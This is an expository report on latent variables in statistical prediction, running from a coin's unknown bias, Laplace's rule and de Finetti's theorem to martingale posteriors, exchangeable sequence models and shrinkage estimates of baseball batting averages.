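# Latent variables in prediction, from the bias of a coin to language models

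## Predicting the flips of a coin whose bias is unknown

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to predict observed ones. Psychologists explain scores on many different tests by a general intelligence that no test measures directly, and economists infer quality of life from wealth, employment, health and education. The simplest example is the bias of a coin, which the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) use to introduce the term in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A forecaster predicting a series of tosses has some opinion about how biased the coin is, and uses the expected bias as the probability of heads on the next toss.

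The tosses are the *observables*, because we have seen or will see their results. The coin's bias, which is its probability of landing heads, is the *latent variable*, usually written θ (theta). We can't see the bias directly, so we have to infer it from the tosses.

### From ten flips to a forecast

The method is more than two centuries old. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), Pierre-Simon Laplace imagines an urn holding two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and draws again, getting white both times. The problem is to find the probability that a third draw will also be white.

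An urn holds either one white ball and one black or two white balls, and two draws, with the ball replaced each time, have both been white. The mixed urn produces this result with probability 1/4, and the all-white urn produces it with certainty. If the two urns were equally likely at the start, the mixed urn now has probability 1/5 and the all-white urn 4/5. The next draw is white with probability 1/2 from the mixed urn and 1 from the all-white urn. Weighting these by the probability of each urn gives an overall probability of 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10 that the next draw is white.

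Each part of that calculation has a modern name. The contents of the urn are the latent variable. The even odds at the start are the *prior*, the probability distribution over the latent variable before any observations. The numbers 1/4 and 1 are *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the observations given each value of the latent variable. Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, here 1/5 and 4/5. The answer, 9/10, comes from the *posterior predictive distribution*, which is the distribution over the next observation after averaging over the posterior.

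A coin's bias can take any value between 0 and 1, so the sum becomes an integral:

p(next | data) = ∫ p(next | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The first factor is the forecast one would make if the bias were known to be θ. The second is the posterior weight on that value. This integration is called *marginalising* over θ, and it removes θ to leave a statement about flips alone. The word "average" can be slightly misleading, because the weights change. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that such a mixture adapts its predictions, because each observation shifts weight towards the hypotheses that forecast it well.

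Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 flips, and that beforehand every bias θ from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely (the uniform prior). The probability of exactly 7 heads in 10 flips is 0.117 for a fair coin, 0.267 for a coin with a bias of 0.7, and less than 0.001 for one with a bias of 0.2. The posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, with one factor of θ for each head and one of 1 − θ for each tail. This is the Beta(8,4) distribution, whose parameters are the counts of heads and tails with 1 added to each. Since the probability of heads given θ is just θ, the integral is the average of θ over the posterior. The average of a Beta(a,b) distribution is a/(a + b), so the next flip is heads with probability 8/12, or 0.667.

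The predicted probability of heads is below 7/10 because it is the average of the posterior, not its peak. The posterior peaks at 0.7 but extends further below that point than above it, since there is more room on that side, and this lowers the average. Equivalently, the uniform prior has the same effect as if the forecaster had already seen one head and one tail.

### Laplace's rule and where it came from

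The same arithmetic works for any counts. After h heads in n flips, with a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Zabell (1989) traces its history in *The Rule of Succession*. Thomas Bayes worked out the underlying theory, apparently between 1746 and 1749, judging by a surviving notebook. He died before publishing it, and his friend Richard Price had the essay printed in 1764. Laplace seems to have found the method independently, and his 1774 memoir spread it. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls the memoir the first widely read presentation of "inverse probability", the old name for reasoning from observed events back to their causes.

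Laplace's rule is for a forecaster who knows only the counts, and he illustrated it with the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, with a sunrise on every one, and put the odds on another sunrise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. People have ridiculed this example ever since, mostly without reading the next sentence, where he adds that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs days and seasons.

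People rarely consider every possible bias equally likely, as the uniform prior assumes, and they certainly don't with coins. Somebody who has handled ordinary change would start with a prior concentrated around one half, such as Beta(50,50), which after 7 heads in 10 flips gives a forecast of 57/110, or 0.518. Critics attacked the uniform prior more than any other part of Laplace's scheme. Zabell recounts how George Boole and Johannes von Kries produced contradictions by dividing up the possibilities in different ways and calling each set equally likely. He concludes that possibilities are equally probable when somebody judges them to be so, a judgment that the calculation requires as an input. In practice, the choice of prior does limited damage because enough data will outweigh most priors. With 70 heads in 100 flips, the uniform prior gives 71/102, or 0.696, which is very close to the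 observed frequency of 0.7.

### Why two heads are likelier than the square of one

Now ask for the probability that the next *two* flips are both heads. Squaring 0.667 gives 0.444, and this is wrong. The first flip is heads with probability 8/12. If it does come up heads, the record stands at 8 in 11, and the rule gives 9/13 for the flip after it. So the probability of two heads is

(8 · 9) / (12 · 13) = 0.462

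The flips of a coin are independent *given the bias*. Someone who knew that the bias θ was 0.6 would learn nothing about the eleventh flip from the first ten. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, which means that two quantities carry no information about each other once a third is known. When the bias is unknown, the flips are correlated, because each one is evidence about the bias, and the bias affects the forecast for all the others. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that the flips do not physically influence one another. The dependence is in the forecaster's probabilities, and a forecaster who assumed full independence could never learn anything from past flips. Laplace wrote that a run of heads suggests a "secret cause" in the make-up of the coin, but that if one changes the coin at every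 throw, the past sheds no light on the future.

The probability of two heads is the average of θ² over the posterior, which exceeds the square of the average θ by exactly the variance of θ. Here that variance is 0.017, which is the correction from 0.444 to 0.462. The correction shrinks as the forecaster sees more flips and becomes surer of the bias.

A common shortcut, which statisticians call plugging in, is to pick one best estimate of the bias and calculate as if it were the true value. The table compares this with averaging over the posterior, for the coin with 7 heads in 10 flips.

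| Outcome | Plug in 0.7 | Plug in 0.667 | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next flip heads | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Next two both heads | 0.490 | 0.444 | 0.462 |
| Next two, one of each | 0.420 | 0.444 | 0.410 |
| Next two both tails | 0.090 | 0.111 | 0.128 |

Using the posterior average as the coin's bias gives the right probability for a single flip, but for two flips it understates the probabilities of two heads and of two tails. No single estimate of the bias would fix both, because matching the forecasts in the last column takes a bias of 0.679 for two heads and 0.642 for two tails.

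The further ahead one looks, the worse it gets. Ten more heads in a row have probability 0.017 if one plugs in 0.667, and 0.055 if one averages, more than three times as much. Cook (2016), in *Uncertainty in a probability*, makes the point with a drug that worked for 7 patients in 10. Anyone certain of a 70% success rate should expect between 60 and 80 successes among the next 100 patients. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate widens that to somewhere between 30 and 100. (Cook uses a slightly different posterior, Beta(7,3), whose average is exactly 0.7. A reader who redid the two-patient sum with Laplace's rule arrived at the 0.462 above.)

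### What the bias is, and what it is not

Some of the numbers in this example are equal, and they are easy to confuse. The observed frequency of heads, 0.7, describes only the ten flips, and coins of many different biases could have produced it. The bias is a fact about the coin, and Zabell lists three readings of such an "unknown probability": the frequency that heads would approach in an endless run of flips, a physical tendency of the coin, or an objective chance. On any of these readings, the bias has a single value that stays the same when the forecaster's opinion changes.

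The prediction, 0.667, is what someone should expect given the flips they have seen, so two people who have watched different flips of the same coin can properly make different predictions. Fortini and Petrone describe the predictive distribution as a rule for learning and warn against reading it as the mechanism that produces the next observation. For a single flip, the predicted probability equals the expected bias, so Levinstein and Herrmann's forecaster can use one in place of the other.

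Confusing a belief about the latent variable with a prediction can lead to large errors. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior probability that the coin favours heads (θ > 1/2) is 0.887. This is higher than the 0.667 probability that the next toss is heads, because a coin may favour heads only slightly. Price calculated a probability of the first kind for the sunrise and found that the remaining doubt halves with each new day. The naturalist Buffon later mistook a figure of the same form for the probability of the sunrise itself, and Laplace corrected him. After ten sunrises, Buffon's formula gives 0.999, and Laplace's gives 11/12, or 0.917.

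Many statisticians would call θ a parameter and keep "latent variable" for hidden quantities attached to single observations, such as the topic of one document in a large collection. The distinction is less clear in Bayesian work, where parameters have probability distributions like every other unknown. *Stochastic Variational Inference* (2012) describes its "global hidden variables" as parameters endowed with a prior, and *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (2025) uses "global latent variables" for what older textbooks call the parameters. *Population Empirical Bayes* (2014) gives the usual test, which is that local latent variables grow in number with the observations while global ones do not. The bias of a coin is global because there is one θ however many times the coin is flipped. This report calls both kinds latent variables, because all that matters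 for prediction is that nobody observes the variable and the forecast depends on it.

### Language models as next-item predictors

In machine learning, "parameter" has yet another meaning. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the field's standard textbook, defines a *language model* as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", such a model might assign probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and small probabilities to thousands of other words. The model actually predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A *prompt* is the text a user supplies for the model to continue.

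A model that gives the probability of each item in a sequence from the items before it is called *autoregressive*. Most language models now in use are of this type. Chaining the forecasts together gives the probability of a whole sequence:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is an identity of probability theory and assumes nothing about language. Any distribution over sequences can take this form, whatever produced the sequences.

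Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate how one works with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes the vector at every position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at "the" into probabilities for the next token. "Angels", Trout's baseball team, should get a high probability. The numbers computed along the way are the network's internal *activations*, and they differ for every text.

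A language model's parameters are the numbers that determine how each layer computes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. *Pretraining* sets their values by running the model over text, more than 15 trillion tokens in Llama's case, and adjusting them to make the token that came next more probable. The standard penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to that token. After training, the parameters stay the same for every prompt, so they are not latent variables in the sense of the coin's bias. If a language model does work out something hidden behind a particular text, it has to do so in its activations, which it computes afresh for each prompt.

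The coin predictor is also an autoregressive model, with a vocabulary of two tokens. It takes a history of flips and returns a probability for each possible next flip. Zabell applies it to the sequence heads, tails, heads, heads. The probabilities it assigns to the flips that occurred are 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and their product is 1/20. Integrating θ³(1 − θ) over all possible biases necessarily gives the same result. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, write the posterior predictive formula as a next-token predictor and train small transformers on sequences of 100 flips, with a new bias drawn for each sequence. They can then compare the network's predictions with the exact ideal given by Laplace's rule.

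The bias was essential to deriving the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2), but the rule itself uses only observable counts. These counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past. One programmer could build the predictor from two counters and a division without ever having heard of a bias, while another could store a full posterior curve, update it after each flip and integrate. The two programs would print the same probability after every possible sequence of flips, so nobody could tell from the forecasts alone which one was running. Still, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's gives the conditions under which forecasts like these can be interpreted in terms of a hidden bias, and Levinstein and Herrmann would be surprised if latent variables of some kind were no use in describing how language models predict text.

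## When a sequence can be treated as having a hidden cause

De Finetti's condition is that the sequence be *exchangeable* for the forecaster, meaning that its probability stays the same however its items are reordered. Laplace's rule meets this condition. For example, it gives heads, tails, heads, heads a probability of 1/20, and it gives heads, heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is also 1/20.

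Exchangeable flips need not be independent, but exchangeability is still a strong assumption. Ten flips can come out in 1,024 ways, and a forecaster could give each its own probability. If order is irrelevant, eleven numbers determine all these probabilities, one for each possible total of heads. Someone who believes in hot streaks does not have exchangeable beliefs, because they consider five heads followed by five tails more likely than alternating heads and tails.

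### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s de Finetti proved that exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of flips are equivalent to beliefs about a coin of unknown bias. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, give the modern statement. If an infinite sequence of flips is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over biases such that any particular run of h heads and t tails has probability

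p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dμ(θ)

This is the marginalisation from the coin example, with μ as the prior. Such a mixture is exchangeable because the formula depends only on the counts. More surprisingly, the converse also holds. A forecaster who is sure that order doesn't matter implicitly has exactly one prior over biases, even if they have never thought about biases.

The reason lies in long-run frequencies. Suppose 60% of N flips are heads. By exchangeability, every ordering of those heads and tails is equally probable, so the first few flips behave like balls drawn at random without replacement from an urn of N balls, 60% of them marked "heads". The probability that the first two are both heads is 0.333 if N is 10, 0.358 if N is 100 and 0.3598 if N is 1,000. For two independent flips of a coin with bias 0.6, it is 0.36. The gap closes because removing one ball from a large urn barely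 changes the mix that is left. As N grows, the share of heads among the first N flips also approaches a limit, θ. The prior is the forecaster's opinion about where that limit will fall.

Fortini and Petrone add that the forecaster's predictions converge to the same limit as the frequencies. Uncertainty about the bias is therefore uncertainty about that limit, and anyone who could see the infinite sequence would know the bias.

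A forecasting rule that uses only the counts must meet a second condition, given by Fortini and Petrone, to be exchangeable. Swapping the next two outcomes must leave their joint probability unchanged. An overconfident forecaster who squares the terms in Laplace's rule, predicting heads with probability (h + 1)² / ((h + 1)² + (t + 1)²), fails this condition. Heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 = 0.04, but heads, tails, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.05, so no prior over biases could produce these forecasts.

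### Two balls in an urn

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and we draw both without replacement. Red then black has probability 1/2, and so does black then red, so the draws are exchangeable. If they were a mixture over some bias θ towards red, the average of θ² would have to be 0, because two reds are impossible, and so θ would certainly be 0. Two blacks are also impossible, so by the same argument θ would certainly be 1, which is a contradiction. Gavalakis and colleagues credit this example to the statistician Persi Diaconis.

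As with the coin, an unknown bias can only make repeats more likely, whereas drawing without replacement makes them less likely. These two draws also can't be extended to an exchangeable sequence of three. Among three draws of two colours, at least two must match, so some pair would have a positive chance of matching. Exchangeability would then require every pair to have that same chance, but the first two draws never match.

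Long finite sequences come close to obeying the theorem, and Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the gap in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). If n exchangeable observations each take one of c values, the distribution of the first k lies within 2ck/n of some mixture of independent sequences, where distance is twice the largest difference between the two probabilities of any event. For coin flips c is 2, so the bound is 4k/n. For the first 10 flips out of 1,000 the bound is 0.04, so the mixture's probability for any event is off by at most 0.02. For both balls from the two-ball urn, k and n are both 2 and the bound is 4, which is no constraint because the distance can never exceed 2. When the observations can take infinitely many values, the bound becomes k(k − 1)/n. Diaconis and Freedman gave examples showing that neither rate can be improved.

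The failure seldom matters in practice because of these bounds. A pollster who asks a yes-or-no question of 1,000 people picked at random from 40 million is drawing without replacement, but the distance is at most 0.0001.

### An urn that behaves like a coin

*Pólya's urn* starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each draw, we return the ball and add another of the same colour. After r reds in n draws, the urn holds r + 1 red balls out of n + 2, so the next draw is red with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. Seven reds in ten draws leave 8 red balls and 4 black, so the forecast is 8/12, the same as for the coin with 7 heads in 10 flips.

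This urn procedure doesn't use a bias. It began as a model of contagion, in which each case makes further cases more likely, and each draw physically changes the odds of the next. Yet the draws are exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem applies and gives a uniform prior. The share of red balls settles to a limit that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A statistician given only the results could not distinguish such urns from coins with uniformly chosen biases.

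The two records are produced differently, though. A coin has its bias before the first flip, and the bias helps to produce every result. The urn's limit results from the draws, especially the early ones, so it is not their hidden cause. Removing the ten added balls from the urn would return the next draw to even odds, whereas tearing up the record of ten flips would not change the coin.

### Whether the bias is more than a convenience

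Many statisticians think the theorem justifies talking about an unknown bias. If a forecaster judges that order is irrelevant, the usual Bayesian prior and likelihood follow. Gavalakis and colleagues note that the theorem has long been used to justify treating probability as personal judgment. *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) describes it as close to a single organising principle for hierarchical models, in which latent variables depend on other latent variables.

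De Finetti held that probabilities belong to observable events, and he regarded a parameter such as θ as "metaphysical". He saw a distribution over the coin's bias as an intermediate step between past flips and predictions of future ones. Fortini and Petrone, who are sympathetic to this view, warn that the standard description of observations as independent "given" some distribution can misleadingly suggest that a true distribution exists. They also point out that when someone samples from an urn of unknown composition, the composition is already fixed. It was not drawn at random from the prior, which describes only the forecaster's ignorance.

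The theorem doesn't settle which view is right. It proves the two descriptions equivalent, so any run of flips supports both equally. Pólya's urn shows that exchangeability alone is not enough to infer a physical cause, but it is no argument against biases in coins, for which there is other evidence, such as the shape of a bent coin. De Finetti's position also has a weakness, since nobody can observe the limit of an endless run of flips either. Philosophers call the broader question of whether science could do without unobservables altogether the theoretician's dilemma.

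### Starting from the forecasts

De Finetti's view has proved useful in practice because statisticians can check a forecast against what happens next. A statistician who takes this approach specifies the probability of the next observation given any past. These forecasts determine the probability of every sequence by the chain rule, and any prior has to be derived from them.

An assumption about forecasts can determine the form of the prior. Fortini and Petrone recount a result that Zabell proved from an argument by the logician W. E. Johnson. Suppose exchangeable observations fall into three or more categories, every sequence is possible, and the observations are not independent. If the forecast for each category j depends only on its own count nⱼ and the total n, then it must be (αⱼ + nⱼ)/(α + n) for some positive constants αⱼ that add up to α. This is Laplace's rule with adjustable starting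 counts, and it corresponds to a Dirichlet prior, the many-category version of the Beta distribution.

In other cases, researchers had the forecasting rule years before they identified the prior. The *Indian buffet process* models data in which each object has an unknown number of features. Its inventors described the objects as diners in a queue and the features as dishes. Diner n + 1 takes each previously chosen dish with probability equal to the number of earlier diners who chose it, divided by n + 1, and then tries a random number of new dishes. The rule defines an exchangeable distribution, and people could use it before other researchers worked out the implied prior.

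In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) use forecasts to derive uncertainty about a latent quantity. They start from the idea that we are uncertain about a parameter only because observations are missing. If we had the entire population, we could calculate the parameter. So they fill in the missing data by simulation, a procedure they call *predictive resampling*.

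For the coin with 7 heads in 10 flips, a program would simulate an eleventh flip with probability 8/12 of heads, update the counts, simulate a twelfth from the new forecast, and continue for thousands of flips. It would then record the overall share of heads and start again from the original ten flips. This is equivalent to running Pólya's urn starting with 8 red balls and 4 black. The shares of heads across runs follow the Beta(8,4) posterior, with about 89% of runs ending above one half.

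Fong and colleagues show the same thing for measurements whose average is unknown. They generated 10 observations from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. With a standard normal prior, the exact posterior for the unknown average has mean 1.84 and variance 1/11. They then repeatedly simulated 1,000 further observations, and the final estimates from these runs had almost exactly that distribution. Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem guarantees that the match becomes exact as the simulated data grow without limit.

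Their main proposal is to keep the simulation but drop the requirement that the forecasts come from a prior. The forecasts need only form a *martingale*, which means that the forecaster expects the next forecast to equal the current one on average. Laplace's rule has this property. If the current forecast of heads is 8/12, the next will be 9/13 after heads and 8/13 after tails, and the average of these, weighted by 8/12 and 4/12, is 8/12. The condition is weaker than exchangeability but still ensures that forecasts and frequencies converge to a common limit. The distribution of that limit, or of any other quantity calculated from the completed data, is the *martingale posterior*.

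One advantage is that nobody has to state beliefs about parameters that may have no meaning outside the model. Another is speed, since the updates Fong and colleagues use avoid the long random simulations that Bayesian computation often requires. A drawback is that the order of the data may affect the answer, although Fortini and Petrone show that such sequences become exchangeable in the long run. Statisticians have since extended the method to time series and mixture models, and *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) applies it to a family of distributions over directions. That paper calls the approach "prior-free" in the sense that nobody specifies a prior explicitly. This is a fair description, but the choice of forecasting rule still introduces assumptions, as the choice of prior did. Someone who picks Laplace's rule, for example,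 has implicitly picked the uniform prior.

A poor rule can also give false confidence. Fortini and Petrone derive an approximation in which the width of the posterior depends on how much each new observation changes the forecast. Small changes make the posterior narrow, which is right if the forecast already reflects a lot of data but wrong if the rule merely adjusts slowly. In the extreme case, a rule that always predicts heads with probability 1/2 never changes its forecast, so it leaves no uncertainty about the bias even though it ignores the flips.

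### Sequence models as Bayesian forecasters

One can use an autoregressive model in the same way. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) describe a system that questions a patient about their mental health. A traditional model would need a prior over mental states, which are hard even to define. A sequence model can instead simulate the patient's answers to questions the system has not yet asked. If the overall pattern of these answers varies widely between simulations, the system is still uncertain about the patient's condition.

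Simulating several steps ahead is necessary to separate uncertainty that more data would remove from randomness that would remain. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone with a uniform prior over its bias both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next flip. But the first gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, and the second gives it 1/3. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies the inability to separate the two kinds of uncertainty as a basic limitation of methods that generate only one step.

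The simulated futures amount to draws from a proper posterior only if the model's forecasts are exchangeable or at least form a martingale, a condition one can test in a language model. Transformers don't meet it automatically, because they normally receive each token's position. Ye and Namkoong tried shuffling the training data, adding a penalty for sensitivity to order, and changing the *causal mask*, which controls the positions each part of the network can draw on. Changing the mask worked best in their small synthetic tests. But a year later, Mittal and colleagues, including Namkoong, proved that recently proposed transformer designs for exchangeable data do not guarantee exchangeability, despite the extra computation. They also found that custom designs can do significantly worse than the standard mask.

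### When order matters

De Finetti saw that exchangeability was often too strong an assumption. He imagined tossing two coins that look almost alike. The tosses of each coin are exchangeable among themselves, but it matters which coin produced which result, and tosses of one are only indirect evidence about the other. Under this weaker assumption, called *partial exchangeability*, each coin has its own bias, and a joint prior connects the two biases.

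The same idea extends to sequences in which each item depends on the one before. A *Markov chain* is a process whose next state depends only on its current state, through fixed transition probabilities. A sequence is *Markov exchangeable* if any two versions with the same first state and the same number of each kind of transition are equally probable. For example, ABAAB and AABAB both start with A and contain two steps from A to B, one from B to A and one from A to A, so they must have equal probability. AAABB has the same letters but different transitions, so its probability may differ.

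Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved that a process that keeps returning to its starting state is Markov exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of Markov chains. The latent variable is then a table of transition probabilities. With two states, this is like having a separate coin for each state that decides where to go next. A forecaster might apply Laplace's rule to each coin, estimating the probability of B after A as one more than the number of times B has followed A, divided by two more than the number of times either state has followed A. For finite sequences, Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, showed that a short stretch of a longer Markov exchangeable sequence is nearly a mixture of Markov chains, provided that the sequence's probabilities also do not change over time.

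Ordinary text satisfies neither condition. An exchangeable model would have to give "the dog bit the man" and "man the the bit dog" the same probability. A Markov exchangeable model of words could give those two different probabilities, but it would have to treat "the match ended and the crowd left the stadium" and "the crowd left the match ended and the stadium" as equally likely, because both begin with "the" and contain exactly the same pairs of neighbouring words. Letting each word depend on several previous words would fix this example, but that isn't always enough, since a pronoun can refer to someone whose name appeared pages earlier.

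Exchangeability is a better assumption for units larger than tokens. Ye and Namkoong expect it of whole documents or question-and-answer pairs, and say explicitly that they don't expect it of tokens. It also suits the examples in a prompt, since a list of words with their French translations gives the same information in any order. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) assumes that the examples within a task are exchangeable, and specifies that this assumption is about the process generating the data, not the network. A network could learn from exchangeable examples and still change its answer when they are reordered. Some older models of text treated even the words in a document as exchangeable to infer its topics, although this discards grammar.

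De Finetti's theorem therefore provides no latent variable for the tokens of a text, but a sequence can have one without being exchangeable. Any distribution over texts has a trivial latent variable that explains nothing: the complete text, chosen in advance and revealed one token at a time. A useful latent variable has to be simpler than the text, as a topic or an author's native language is, and still improve the predictions.

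## Why statisticians model unobserved quantities

Statisticians often use latent variables that are simpler than the data and improve forecasts. Levinstein and Herrmann call them commonplace, citing Everitt's textbook *An introduction to latent variable models* (1984). Their names vary by field and include random effects, common factors, latent classes and frailties, but Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2007), in *Latent Variable Modelling*, find that they share a very similar mathematical structure. The table gives an example from each of four large families.

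| Family | Latent | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis and test scoring | A student's ability | Answers to exam questions | Answers to other questions |
| Mixture models | Whether a patient has a disease | Results of several diagnostic tests | The result of another test |
| Hierarchical models | Each batter's ability, and how ability varies between batters | Hits early in the season | Hits later in the season |
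| State-space models | An aircraft's position | Noisy blips on a radar screen | The aircraft's next position |

Factor analysis goes back to Charles Spearman, who argued in 1904 that intelligence consists of one general factor plus a specific factor for each subject, such as mathematics or music. The method treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors, plus an error. Exam boards need a version for answers that are simply right or wrong. In the simplest one, a student of ability a answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

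e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The answers are independent given the student's ability, just as coin flips are independent given the coin's bias. The number of correct answers is a sufficient statistic for ability, as the number of heads is for the bias.

A mixture model assumes that each case belongs to one of several hidden groups. *Topic models* extend this by letting each document draw on several groups. *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat* (Blei, 2014) shows the topics from one such model of 1.8 million *New York Times* articles. One topic has "game", "season" and "team" among its most common words, and another has "stock", "bank" and "financial", although the model used no subject labels.

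In a state-space model, the latent variable changes over time. In one type, the *hidden Markov model*, an unseen state changes step by step and each observation depends on the current state. In speech recognition, the states are words and the observations are sounds. The *Kalman filter* estimates unseen quantities that are continuous, such as the position of an aircraft.

### Forecasting 18 batting averages

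The best-known example of a hierarchical model comes from baseball. A batting average is the share of a player's official turns at bat that produce a hit, so .400 means 40%, and a "point" is .001. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of 1970 to forecast their averages for the rest of the season. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter who had 18 hits, for an average of .400. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

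Luck has a large effect on a batting average over only 45 at-bats, so it is risky to forecast that each player will carry on at the same rate. A player whose true average is .265, the average of the group, will typically bat about 66 points above or below it over 45 at-bats through luck alone. Efron and Morris therefore estimated how much of the spread between players was due to luck. If we divide each player's squared distance from the group average by the variance due to luck, the results for 18 equally good players would add up to 17 on average. The actual total was about 19, so the players' records differed only slightly more than luck alone would be expected to produce.

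Efron and Morris put the share due to luck at 15/19, or 79%. (The 15 is the number of players minus 3, which makes the estimate correct on average.) They then moved each player's average 79% of the way towards the group's:

forecast = group average + 0.21 × (player's average − group average)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. For Clemente it gives .265 + 0.21 × .135 = .293. Efron and Morris worked on a transformed scale, on which luck has about the same variance for every player, and got .290.

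| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken forecast | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Frank Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Max Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 on the transformed scale, and its forecasts were closer for 15 of the 18 players. On the ordinary scale, the typical (root-mean-square) error fell from 65 points to 35. John Tukey had said in 1972 that savings from such methods would not exceed ten percent in practice. Most of the improvement came from using the group average. Efron and Morris's figures imply that forecasting that average, .265, for every player would have given a typical error of 37 points.

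As in the coin example, the estimates used a prior, which here came from the whole group of players and was equivalent to about 170 at-bats at an average of .265. Laplace had to assume his prior, but Efron and Morris estimated theirs from the players' records. This approach, called *empirical Bayes*, is possible whenever there are enough similar cases.

Shrinkage can help even if the players' abilities don't come from a common distribution. Willard James and Charles Stein proved the underlying theorem in 1961, and the textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* gives a version for shrinking towards the group average. If there are at least four quantities to estimate, and the noise in each is normal with the same known variance, shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. The gain is small when the true values are far apart.

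The theorem applies to the total error, so shrinkage can make an individual forecast worse. Clemente's shrunken forecast was slightly worse than his raw average, 56 points too low instead of 54 too high. The same chapter simulates 1,000 starts of 90 at-bats for each player, and Clemente's shrunken forecast falls below his true .346 in every one. He had led the league over the previous several years, so a baseball fan would not have grouped him with 17 ordinary hitters. One remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move any forecast. When Efron and Morris capped the adjustment at about two-thirds of the standard deviation due to luck, Clemente's forecast became .351, and the group's total error was still a third of what it had been without shrinkage.

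### What else a shared distribution makes possible

Pooling helps most where data are scarcest. Efron and Morris also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest recorded rate was 29% above what its age distribution would predict, but that figure was very imprecise, and pooling reduced it to 3.5%. The second-highest city's figure was much more precise, and pooling reduced it only from 21% to 19%, which put that city above the first.

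A hierarchical model can also make a forecast for someone with no record. Suppose a nineteenth player from the same pool has not batted yet. The best forecast is .265, and judging by the estimated spread of ability, his true average is probably between .200 and .330. Estimating the eighteen players' averages separately would give no forecast for him.

Latent variables also make missing data easier to handle. If a student skips question 7, that question drops out of the likelihood, and the other answers still provide evidence about ability. This works only if the reason for the gap is unrelated to the missing answer. A student who skips every question they would have got wrong will seem more able than they are. In some data sets, most values are missing. For example, Netflix ran a competition to predict how users would rate films they had not yet seen. Blei describes models that give each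 user and each film a short list of hidden numbers and predict a rating by combining the two lists. Extensions of these models were important to the winning entry.

Finally, a latent variable lets statisticians use one kind of observation to predict another. Suppose a student's ability is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and they answer two questions of difficulty 0 correctly. The probability of this is 0.07 at the lower ability and 0.53 at the higher one, so the posterior probability of the higher ability is 0.88. The probability that the student answers a question of difficulty 2 correctly is 0.05 at the lower ability and 0.27 at the higher one. Weighting these by the posterior gives 0.24, up from 0.16 before the student had answered anything. A record of how often students get the easier questions right would not be enough for this forecast, which also requires a model of how performance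 on both kinds of question depends on ability.

### When the model is wrong

These benefits depend on the model being roughly right. A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Models usually are misspecified, and *Misspecification in Statistical Models* finds very few cases where we should think one is not.

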